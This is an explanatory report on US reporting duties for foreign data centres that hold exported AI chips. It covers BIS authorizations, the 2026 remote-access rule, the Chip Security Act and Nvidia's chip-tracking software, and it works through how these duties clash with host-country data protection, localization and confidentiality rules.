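# US reporting requirements for exported AI chips and the data laws of importing countries

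## Export licences, chip telemetry and data sovereignty: the background

The United States controls exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. For some sales, it also requires information after delivery, such as how many chips a foreign data centre holds, where they are and who rents them. The data centre's host country has its own laws about which data may leave and which governments may see it. "Data sovereignty" is a loose term for a state's claim to decide these matters within its territory. The operator may also have promised its customers confidentiality.

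In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on AI chips, created a standing approval for foreign data centres called the Data Center Validated End User authorization. Applicants may have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, and the host government must give assurances about the safety of the technology, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Approved operators must then keep an inventory log and report to BIS twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Suppose an operator near Riyadh wants several thousand Nvidia chips under this authorization, and one of its customers is a bank. The bank's contract forbids the operator to tell anyone how the bank uses the machines, and the usage records name individual employees, whose data local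 law protects. The operator can easily count its chips for BIS, but if BIS asks who the customers are and how much computing each one bought, the operator may have to breach the contract, break local law or give up the chips.

The bank is hypothetical, and its conflict is inferred from the US duty, the contract and the local law, not taken from a recorded dispute. Lawyers do expect such conflicts. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns that conflicting laws may make it unfeasible for a party to comply with every country that claims jurisdiction over a transaction. The law firm gives the example of a customer in China that may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to it. The firm suggests a clause that names no country's law and has each side promise to give the other the accurate information it needs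 for its own compliance, but concedes that this makes the contract less certain.

### BIS, export licences and why the law stays with the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An export licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the regulations otherwise forbid. The application states the goods, the quantity, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS can attach duties, called licence conditions, to its approval. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved to case-by-case review of licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau, provided that certain conditions were met. According to Morgan Lewis, one condition was that the recipient screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized third parties from accessing the chips remotely.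 A licence condition like this can bind a foreign company that has never applied to BIS.

The buyer owns the chip after the sale, but it remains under US jurisdiction. The regulations cover "reexport", which is shipment from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer", which is a change of user or use within the same country. Avellar and Grunewald quote the principle from the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice's *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024): "the law follows the goods". The "foreign direct product" rules extend US jurisdiction further, to certain items that foreign factories make with US technology, even if those items never enter the United States.

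A data centre that only runs the chips can also be liable. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, store, finance or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. "Knowledge" here includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. Morgan Lewis point to a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter paid $140 million over violations that it had reason to know about, the first of its kind to rest on that part of the definition.

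BIS can itself impose civil penalties on foreign companies, but criminal cases depend on the Justice Department and on extradition. BIS often cannot see what happens inside a foreign company's facilities. Tracking a chip that passes through such a company requires access to its records and perhaps an inspection, which Avellar and Grunewald think may be impractical unless the two governments cooperate formally.

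### Why US officials want information after delivery

Smuggling is the oldest reason for requiring reports on exported chips. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the case, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. These are allegations, but they show that a visual check of labels may prove little. BIS's files are of limited help, because licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, and the general record-keeping rules do not require a log of the equipment currently installed. To detect smuggling, officials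 need to know the chips' identity, number and location.

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on a chip of the same model in a third country, and the chip stays where the exporter said it would be. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not bar data centres from offering such access. BIS now takes a stricter view of some past deployments, in statements that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls significant but contestable.

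The remote-access rule, an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the gap by requiring a licence when a party supplying the chips knows that a data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the operation. BIS's January rule on China placed the H200 among chips with a TPP below 21,000, so it takes more than 570 chips of that class to reach the threshold. The licence requirement also applies if an operator takes on such a customer later, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Operators therefore have to know who ultimately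 owns each customer and how much computing each one receives.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" where older rules used "artificial intelligence", so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip. According to a footnote, the change comes from Executive Order 14434, which replaced the older term with the new one.

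The third worry is what customers train. BIS says it fears that large volumes of computing will produce models that help to develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage for countries of concern. Yet the remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show. The same customer using the same chips may therefore need a licence for one program but not for another. Customer names and computing totals are not enough to establish which program ran. That requires records of the work itself, which customers have most reason to keep private.

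### Telemetry and attestation

BIS lacks the staff and money to collect all this information through site visits. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not fully cover the shortfall. They favour checks that private companies can run with existing technology.

Telemetry is data that a machine sends out about its own condition. Data centre operators already rely on it to monitor the temperature, load and faults of thousands of chips. Compliance telemetry is data that a chip, server or data centre sends out to show that export rules are being followed. Nvidia's monitoring software could carry it. A plain message is weak evidence, however, because anyone can type a serial number into a file.

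Attestation deals with that weakness. It is a statement, signed with a key held in the hardware, that proves which chip is responding and which firmware or software it runs. In a typical exchange, the checker sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with a measurement of its firmware. The checker then tests the signature against the public key that matches the chip's secret key. Because the number is new each time, an old response cannot be reused. A dummy server with a copied sticker cannot produce a valid signature because it lacks the secret key.

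A valid signature does not show where the chip is, so one method also measures how long the chip takes to reply to trusted "landmark" servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres. Network delay can only make the chip look farther away than it is, and using several landmarks narrows the area where it could be. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, though it offers limited visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

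Reporting a chip's identity and location does not require a customer's name, because that data can come from the hardware. Data on customer ownership and usage comes from the operator's business records, so foreign laws apply to it differently.

### Localization, data protection and foreign access

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country, though people often use the term for any law that keeps data out of foreign hands. Some localization laws require only that a copy stay in the country and allow another to be sent abroad, while stricter ones forbid the data to leave at all. An operator that must keep its logs in the country may therefore still be allowed to send BIS an extract.

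Data protection law governs how data about identifiable people is used and sent abroad. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known example. A chip's serial number normally identifies nobody, and neither does the name of a large company. But the remote-access rule calls for due diligence on direct and indirect owners, and a chain of companies usually ends in named shareholders and directors. Usage logs can also identify the employee who started a job. These laws commonly permit transfers abroad on conditions, so the operator may need to find a legal ground for sending the data, or remove the names.

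A foreign-access rule restricts giving data to another country's authorities, whether or not the data is personal, so deleting names from a report would not exempt it. An operator might lawfully send a table of serial numbers to its parent company abroad but need permission to send it to BIS. Reports that pass through a chip vendor are harder to classify, because the operator gives the data to a private company, which may later pass it to the US government.

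A confidentiality clause in a customer contract is a separate obstacle. It is easier to overcome than a statute because the customer can waive it, provided that the operator asks before the report is due.

### How US duties reach each jurisdiction

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A contains members of the international export-control regimes and other favoured partners. Group D contains countries of concern, with subgroups for national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Advanced AI chips need a licence for destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. The November rule extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of smuggling risk.

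| Place | Country group | Main route of US duties, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | D:3 and D:4; not in Group A | Export licences and the conditions attached to them |
| United Arab Emirates | A:5 since 10 July 2026; no longer in Group D | Licences, or a place on the list of approved recipients |
| European Union | All 27 members in Group A, none in Group D | Remote-access rule and vendor terms |
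| India | A:5; not in Group D | Remote-access rule and vendor terms |

AI chip exports to Saudi Arabia require a licence because US export rules mark the country for missile technology, and the US can use that licence to impose reporting. Morgan Lewis quote the administration's promise that licences under a publicly announced authorization for certain Middle Eastern countries would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

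The UAE's entry into A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps it for everyone except government agencies and approved companies. The November rule amends the same part of the regulations, but its summary includes no change for the UAE, so the July arrangement appears to stand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still lists India in Country Group A and not in Group D, in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. A chip bound for an Indian company in Mumbai therefore needs no licence on account of its destination, just as a chip bound for a German company in Frankfurt needs none. BIS removed India from D:2, D:3 and D:4 under a bilateral understanding of November 2010, as the agency recorded in a later rule. In 2018 it moved India from A:6 to A:5, citing India's status as a Major Defense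 Partner, according to the agency's summary reprinted in Visual Compliance's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners*. India's position is easily mistaken because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left it out of the allies given the freest access to chips, but BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

A licence may still be required because of who the customer is. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it operates, including in Mumbai or Frankfurt. BIS guidance of May 2025 treats it as a red flag when a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users have no headquarters in China, or when a customer refuses to say where its ultimate parent is. A red flag obliges the exporter to inquire before shipping. An Indian or European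 operator that declines to answer, citing its own country's secrecy law, may be within its rights at home, but its supplier may then be unable to deliver.

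## What US rules and licences require foreign data centres to report

Whether a foreign law blocks a disclosure depends on what US rules require to be disclosed, which varies widely. Some rules require a data centre to send information to BIS on fixed dates. Others require the operator only to establish certain facts and keep the evidence, so nothing leaves the country until a supplier or an official asks for it.

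### The five report items and a worked example

US rules and proposals concern five kinds of information, the "report items":

1. Chip identity and count: the model, the quantity and sometimes the serial number.
2. Location: the building where each chip is installed.
3. Customer identity and ownership: who rents the chips, where that company has its headquarters and who ultimately owns it.
4. Compute used by each customer: the number of chips, or the amount of processing performance, that each one rents.
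5. Records of what was run: job logs, descriptions of projects, or details of the models that a customer trained.

A hypothetical operator has 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A hospital and a bank together rent 1,200, and a software company whose parent is in Hong Kong rents the other 800. An H100 performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (1,980 × 8). The remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP therefore corresponds to about 760 chips. The software company's 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.6 million, so it exceeds the threshold by only about 40 chips.

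An operator's duties depend heavily on its location. An operator in Riyadh needs a licence to import H100s, while one in Frankfurt or Mumbai normally does not. The table sets out the main instruments, including the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require a way to check where exported chips are.

| Instrument | Information | Who supplies it, and to whom | When | Status, early December 2026 |
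|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User authorization | Chip inventory, customers, use of computing power | Data centre to BIS | Twice a year, and on request | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule conditions | Chip inventory by facility, Chinese shareholdings | Approved company to BIS | Twice a year | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Criteria for H200-class sales to China | Customer checks, certain remote users | Recipient to exporter, exporter to BIS | With the licence application | In force |
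| Remote-access rule | Customers' ownership, compute supplied to certain companies | Data centre to BIS if it needs a licence; suppliers may also ask | Before a shipment or a change of use that needs a licence | In force |
| Cloud customer-identification proposal | Foreign customers' identity, some AI training | Customers to US cloud providers, and providers to the Commerce Department | On opening an account and afterwards | Proposed in 2024 |
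| Chip Security Act | Chip location, diversion, tampering | Mainly licence holders to BIS | When they learn of a problem | Bill under negotiation |

Individual licences can add their own terms, as those for the large Gulf projects do. Nvidia has a separate requirement for cloud providers outside the United States.

### Twice-yearly reports from validated data centres

The Data Center Validated End User authorization requires the data centre itself to report regularly. It lets an approved operator receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in any country where advanced chips need a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. It could replace a series of licences for an operator in Riyadh, but would serve no purpose for one in Frankfurt, where advanced chips don't need a licence.

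The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) requires an approved operator to report by 15 July on the first half of the year and by 15 January on the second half. The report covers, "as appropriate", the current inventory of controlled items, when they arrived and who received them. It also describes how the operator is using its computing power and lists current customers "with a description of their utilization".

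That last phrase is vague, because a description of the hospital's utilization might be a figure, such as 400 chips on average, or an account of the diagnostic model that the hospital is training. The account is far more sensitive because it begins to cover what was run as well as how much compute was used. The inventory duty is also less precise than it might seem, because the rule does not mention serial numbers. BIS can settle such points in the letter that grants the authorization, where it also sets conditions for the individual operator. It expected only about ten applications under the rule, few enough to treat one by one.

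The report doesn't have to list the chips' location separately, because BIS authorizes named sites and an operator may move chips within the country only to another of its own authorized sites. The operator must report any material change to BIS promptly, rather than waiting for the next report in January or July.

The application requires more detail than the regular reports. An applicant describes its dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists, its network, its physical security and its plan for logging and monitoring. It explains how much computing power its various uses require and, if it is a cloud provider, how it controls tenants' access. BIS also asks for a list of current and potential customers, but qualifies the request with "Absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances". An applicant whose national law forbids it to name a customer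 can therefore apply without naming that customer.

The regular reports have no such qualification. An operator that lawfully left its customer list incomplete when it applied must submit the full list six months later, unless "as appropriate" allows it to omit a name or BIS's letter makes an exception. An operator that must keep customer names secret would do well to get that exception in writing before it accepts the authorization. Its government can also raise the problem at that stage, when it gives the Commerce and State Departments the assurances that BIS requires.

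Much of the detailed evidence stays with the operator. An applicant must tell BIS how it logs activity, but the twice-yearly report need not include the logs. BIS can still review records that bear on the reports, and the operator must admit US officials for on-site reviews. The hospital's job records might therefore stay on a server in Riyadh for years and still be open to a visiting US inspector. Letting the inspector view them on a screen in Riyadh raises a separate legal question from exporting the file, namely whether local law treats the viewing as disclosure to a foreign authority.

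A supplier that ships chips to a validated data centre from a third country also reports to BIS twice a year, stating who received the chips, how many there were and what they were worth. BIS can compare those figures with the operator's inventory without learning anything about customers.

If the United States later drops the licence requirement for the operator's country, the licence conditions on the affected items end, but records from the earlier period can still be reviewed.

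### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have added

BIS published a much longer set of conditions for approved data centre companies in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Rescinding the rule should leave the 2024 reporting terms in place, and Avellar and Grunewald treat them as current.

The abandoned conditions show how much reporting BIS was prepared to require. Under the published text, a company would have reported the number and type of its advanced chips at each facility, including those of its parent and subsidiaries, every 1 February and 1 August. It would also have accounted for chips it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. The company would have given BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the broader type of approval, and reported any theft or tampering in transit within 30 days.

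Ownership reporting would have covered stakes far too small to give control. Companies would have had to disclose any shares or debt held by entities headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The only exception was for investments under 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed mainly on exchanges in favoured countries. A bank can probably find out who controls a tenant, but a cloud operator would have needed a long time to trace every lender and small shareholder of its own group.

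BIS chose to have companies keep usage records rather than send them routinely. A company would have generated logs, including logs of fine-tuning and of access to outside software interfaces, kept its compliance records for five years and handed them over if BIS asked. An assessor accredited under a US government scheme would have certified the company's security each year. Because the logs could have stayed in the host country until BIS asked for them, this arrangement would have eased conflict with local law, but only until BIS made a request.

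### Customer lists in sales of H200-class chips to China

Under the January 2026 criteria for H200-class chips going to China and Macau, an exporter that wants case-by-case review, rather than a likely refusal, must collect information from the Chinese recipient and submit it to BIS with the application.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to describe the recipient's "Know Your Customer" procedures, which are the recipient's checks to keep military users and blacklisted companies from accessing the chips remotely. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also list intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

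The list covers only remote customers that are located in one of the listed countries or whose ownership leads back to one. If a Shanghai data centre's remote customers are a hospital in Shanghai, a software company with a Hong Kong parent and a bank in Frankfurt with no such ownership, it lists the hospital because of its location and the software company because of its parent, but not the bank. A validated data centre in Riyadh with the same customers would report all three.

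The exporter must also verify how the recipient and its customers will handle what they produce on the chips. Unless BIS agrees, a recipient that rents out computing power may not pass model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) to anyone not disclosed in the application. To tell whether anyone has broken this restriction, the recipient needs to know something about what its customers trained and where the results went, which a count of chips cannot show. The criteria do not require it to send job logs to BIS.

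BIS collects this information once, with the application, and the criteria set no schedule for later updates. However, they provide that BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy" of the relevant certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The exporter also describes the recipient's physical security and arranges for an independent laboratory in the United States to test the performance of the chips in each shipment, or of a sample of them. The laboratory receives no information about who will use the chips.

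### The remote-access rule

Of these measures, the remote-access rule affects the most operators, because it concerns any data centre, wherever it is, that might serve companies from Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

#### Ownership checks

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all carry out what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "robust due diligence" on their customers. The checks include "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the countries concerned. This is wider than the licence test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

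If a Chinese investment fund owned 4 per cent of the bank, the operator's checks ought to find the holding. But a holding that small would not make the fund the bank's ultimate parent, so the bank's use of the chips would not count towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster point out that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the rule covers the software company if a Hong Kong company is at the top of its ownership chain. If the Hong Kong company belonged to a group in London, the operator would have to find out where the ultimate parent has its headquarters before deciding whether the rule applied.

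The rule covers computing that a data centre provides "to or for" a company from the listed places, directly or indirectly. If the software company rented through a reseller in Dubai, the operator's contract and invoices would name only the reseller, so the operator would have to ask the reseller about its customers. The operator would then hold ownership details about companies that have no contract with it and never agreed to let it pass those details on.

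#### The threshold and linked data centres

The limit of 12 million TPP measures capacity, so on its face, 800 H100s rented for a weekend count as much as 800 rented for a year. To apply the limit, an operator multiplies the number of chips of each model available to the tenant by that model's TPP and adds the results, and does not have to inspect the tenant's jobs.

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the software company rented 500 H100s in Frankfurt and 300 in Paris, each site would be well below the limit, at about 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP, but if the sites were linked, their combined capacity would exceed it. An operator with several sites therefore needs a record of each tenant's chips across its whole network, including sites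 in countries whose laws may restrict sharing customer data between branches.

It is less clear whether operators must add together the computing they provide to several Chinese-owned tenants. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the limit in terms of computing provided to "an entity" headquartered in one of the places concerned. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", and suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest. Two unrelated tenants with 400 chips each would be under the limit if it applies to each tenant, and over it if it applies to their combined total. Until BIS clarifies the point, it is more cautious to add them together. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as topics to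 comment on.

The usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US parts also does not apply under this rule. An operator that buys a server containing the controlled chips from a European or Taiwanese maker is still subject to the rule.

#### When the information leaves the operator

Most of these duties require the data centre to know certain information rather than report it. The only reporting requirement in BIS's summary of the rule covers chips bound for US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or other party making the transfer must meet it. The summary does not require a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, to send BIS an annual list of its customers.

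An exporter that wants to sell the operator more chips needs to know whether the data centre will supply significant computing to companies from the listed places, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the operator. A truthful "no", with a description of the operator's checks, might satisfy the exporter without naming any customers. But an exporter worried about nine-figure penalties may well want more information.

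The second situation is a licence application. If a data centre starts supplying computing above the limit after the chips have arrived, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence. The application would naturally include the tenant's name, its parent, the site and the number of chips. BIS decides these applications case by case, and the process doesn't require information about the hospital or the bank unless BIS asks for it.

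What the chips are used for matters mainly if the operator wants to use the exemption for commercial recommender systems. If the software company says that its 800 chips only rank products for an online shop, the operator has to decide whether to believe it. Job logs would be better evidence than a written assurance, which reveals little about the tenant's work, but they would reveal much more. An operator that applies for a licence anyway does not have to decide this, though BIS may still ask what the chips are for.

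A Chinese-owned company faces a stricter test for buying even a few chips than for renting many. If the software company had bought 800 H100s and installed them in the operator's building, it would have needed a licence, even for a single chip. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates that requirement to November 2023. BIS will presumptively refuse such applications under the January 2026 policy. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises exporters to identify a buyer's parent and headquarters before shipment.

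The new rule may also narrow the benefits of validated status. Operators must not use chips received under the 2024 authorization for any activity described in part 744 of the export regulations, and BIS put the remote-access control in that part, at section 744.24. Together, these provisions suggest that a validated data centre in Riyadh would need a separate licence before it supplied the software company's 800 chips. No recorded BIS decision settles this question.

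#### The 90-day deadline

A data centre that was already above the limit before the rule's publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026 if it wants to continue. That deadline, 17 February 2027, is only 29 days after comments close. A pending application to BIS would apparently not be enough. A data centre without a licence by then would "face future export restrictions", a phrase that does not specify the penalty.

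If the software company is its only customer from the listed places, our example operator could more simply avoid disclosing anything to BIS by cutting that tenant from 800 chips to 750, which would bring the total down to about 11.9 million TPP. It would still have to keep records good enough to show that total if anyone asked.

#### Pressure on governments

BIS will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Those countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export-control system. BIS could also add the foreign companies and individuals involved to the Entity List, its export blacklist, or temporarily ban exports to them.

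BIS's summary does not define tolerating evasion. A privacy law that only delays an answer to BIS seems unlikely to count, and there is no public example of BIS treating one that way. A government that forbade its data centres to disclose their customers' owners to anyone would run a greater risk. The threat gives host governments a reason to find a lawful way to share ownership data, even where their own operators would rather not disclose it.

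### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. The records would have included names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report certain cases in which a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity.

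The proposal covered the US company's service, whether or not any chips were exported. It would not have applied to the example operator if that operator were a German firm running its own data centre without a US cloud provider. If the firm resold a US provider's service, it would have had to collect customer records for the provider, and European data protection law would have applied as soon as it collected them, before anyone sent a report to the US government.

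By the middle of 2025, the department had not made the proposed rule final, so it was not binding. President Trump had by then revoked the 2023 executive order that authorised the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an executive order from January 2021, which the revocation left in place.

### The Chip Security Act and its clause on foreign data laws

The remote-access rule relies on what operators know about their customers, while the Chip Security Act is mainly about whether the chips are where they should be. The Act would apply to every advanced chip sent abroad, including those bound for Frankfurt and Mumbai that need no licence.

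#### The 2025 text

AGORA's database of AI laws and policies reproduces the original bill in full (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). The bill would have given Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that each covered chip carry a location-verification mechanism before export. Anyone holding a licence or other export authorization would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A German data centre that had received its chips without a licence would not normally have had to make such a report, though its chips would have carried the mechanism.

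The first version of the bill would also have let Commerce record the location and current end user of every covered chip and require licence holders to supply that information. Commerce would have studied additional mechanisms, including "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computation a chip performs. This could eventually have given it some knowledge of what customers ran.

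The bill's only sentence on secrecy, under the heading "Privacy", required Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality". It covered the additional mechanisms, but not the basic location check or the central record of end users. The bill did not define "confidentiality", and a bank could not have told from the sentence whether BIS could share its name with another US agency.

#### A choice of mechanisms

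Later drafts gave Commerce and the industry more time and flexibility. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redline from July, extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, so the wording no longer implies that the mechanism is inside the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's version defines the mechanisms to include periodic on-site audits or inventories. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, with Commerce choosing among them. Rehman argues for random or short-notice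 visits because an operator could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled audit.

For data law, how data centres report matters more than how often. An auditor's manual inventory need contain only chip numbers and an address, whereas a signal from the chip sends data over a network, perhaps many times a day, and someone abroad may receive it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and location signals. It also relays Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia staff privately called the measures feasible, although Nvidia's industry association had described them as "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not confirm the account. If Foster is right, Commerce could choose location signals with little concern that the industry cannot build them.

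#### The June 2026 amendment

An amendment of 28 June 2026, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require Commerce to "propose and clarify" how its regulations could apply in countries with data localization or data privacy laws, with flexibility where those laws call for "novel or flexible approaches". Commerce would issue a final rule within a year of enactment, after public consultation. That rule could require a report to BIS when the chip security mechanisms fail to provide the intended confirmation.

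This clause is the clearest acknowledgement in the US texts that the two sets of law may conflict, but it instructs Commerce and does not exempt the operator. Commerce could comply by accepting an on-site count in a country that forbids location signals from leaving, or by letting a report stay in the country until something goes wrong. It could also offer very little. The clause mentions localization and privacy laws but not customer contracts or foreign-access rules, which can apply even to a bare chip inventory.

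Reporting only failures would help limit what operators disclose about their customers. If every H100 in the example is where it should be, the operator has nothing to report about the hospital or the bank. If a chip were missing, the operator would report it and might then be asked which customer had been using it.

#### Whether the clause is in the defence bill

Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Act would be included in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders put forward. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill that the full House had passed with a Senate version that had cleared only the Armed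 Services Committee.

Negotiations were still open in mid-November, and Rehman then expected a final text in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. His support makes the act more likely to be included but does not settle its wording. An amendment posted with the House Rules Committee is not yet part of a bill, and as of early December no final text containing the data-law clause had been confirmed, so operators cannot yet rely on the flexibility the clause would give them.

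### What the example operator must learn and disclose

Under the rules now in force, an operator's duties depend on whether it has validated status. The table compares the reports of a validated operator in Riyadh with the duties of an unlicensed operator in Frankfurt that is subject only to the remote-access rule. The right-hand column assumes that the Frankfurt operator decides to keep the software company at 800 chips and applies for a licence.

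| Report item | Riyadh: regular report to BIS | Frankfurt: must know | Frankfurt: likely to disclose in its application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and count | All 2,000 chips, with dates of receipt | Number and model of chips available to each relevant tenant | The software company's 800 H100s |
| Location | The authorized site, already known to BIS | Which of its sites are linked | The site or sites serving the software company |
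| Customer identity and ownership | Names of all three customers | Ownership of all three, including indirect owners | The software company and its Hong Kong parent |
| Compute used by each customer | A description of use by all three | Total supplied to companies from the listed places | About 12.6 million TPP |
| Records of what was run | A description of use that may touch on this; logs open to review | Enough to judge the recommender exemption, if claimed | The tenant's intended use |

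In Frankfurt, the operator investigates the hospital and the bank but has no standing duty under the rule to name either to BIS. It should be able to show how it established who owns them, with company-register extracts, a signed statement from each customer and the date of the check. Data protection law applies to any personal names in these records, even while they stay in Germany. The records should not include the hospital's medical data or the bank's trading models.

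In Riyadh, the operator must include the same hospital and bank in a report to BIS every six months, although neither has any connection with China. If the bank's contract forbids the operator to disclose that the bank is a customer, the operator needs the bank's consent or an exception from BIS before the first report is due. The operator probably needs a separate licence to serve the software company, and BIS would learn from the report that the company was renting 800 chips.

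If the software company refuses to identify its owners, it would be hard for either operator to plead ignorance, because each already knows about the Hong Kong parent. The operator could apply for a licence with the facts it has, reduce the tenant's allocation to fewer than 760 chips, or end the contract. If it does nothing, it risks a violation, and by staying silent it could also lose the next shipment of chips for the hospital and the bank.

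## How telemetry and attestation travel from the chip to Nvidia and US officials

The operators in Frankfurt and Riyadh may soon have to report to Nvidia as well as to BIS. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), it plans to require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia is imposing the requirement itself, so it can apply in Frankfurt, where advanced chips normally need no licence.

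### From an optional service to a vendor requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia initially presented Fleet Intelligence as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help operators spot overheating, power spikes and failing parts. Nvidia did not mention export rules, and it denied that its chips contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The Decoder, citing Reuters, was already reporting that the software could also indicate which country a chip was operating in. According to TechInformed, Nvidia planned to enable this first on its Blackwell chips because they have stronger attestation than the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

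By May 2026, any owner, operator or cloud tenant of Nvidia's data centre chips could use the service for free. It was becoming less optional in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

Nvidia's November announcement also puts pressure on non-US neoclouds generally to track the locations of their GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia made the announcement while Congress was questioning its export compliance, and that it also announced a new compliance chief who will report to the chief executive and the board. It is unclear when the requirement takes effect. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) treats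 it as imposed on 30 November, but *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

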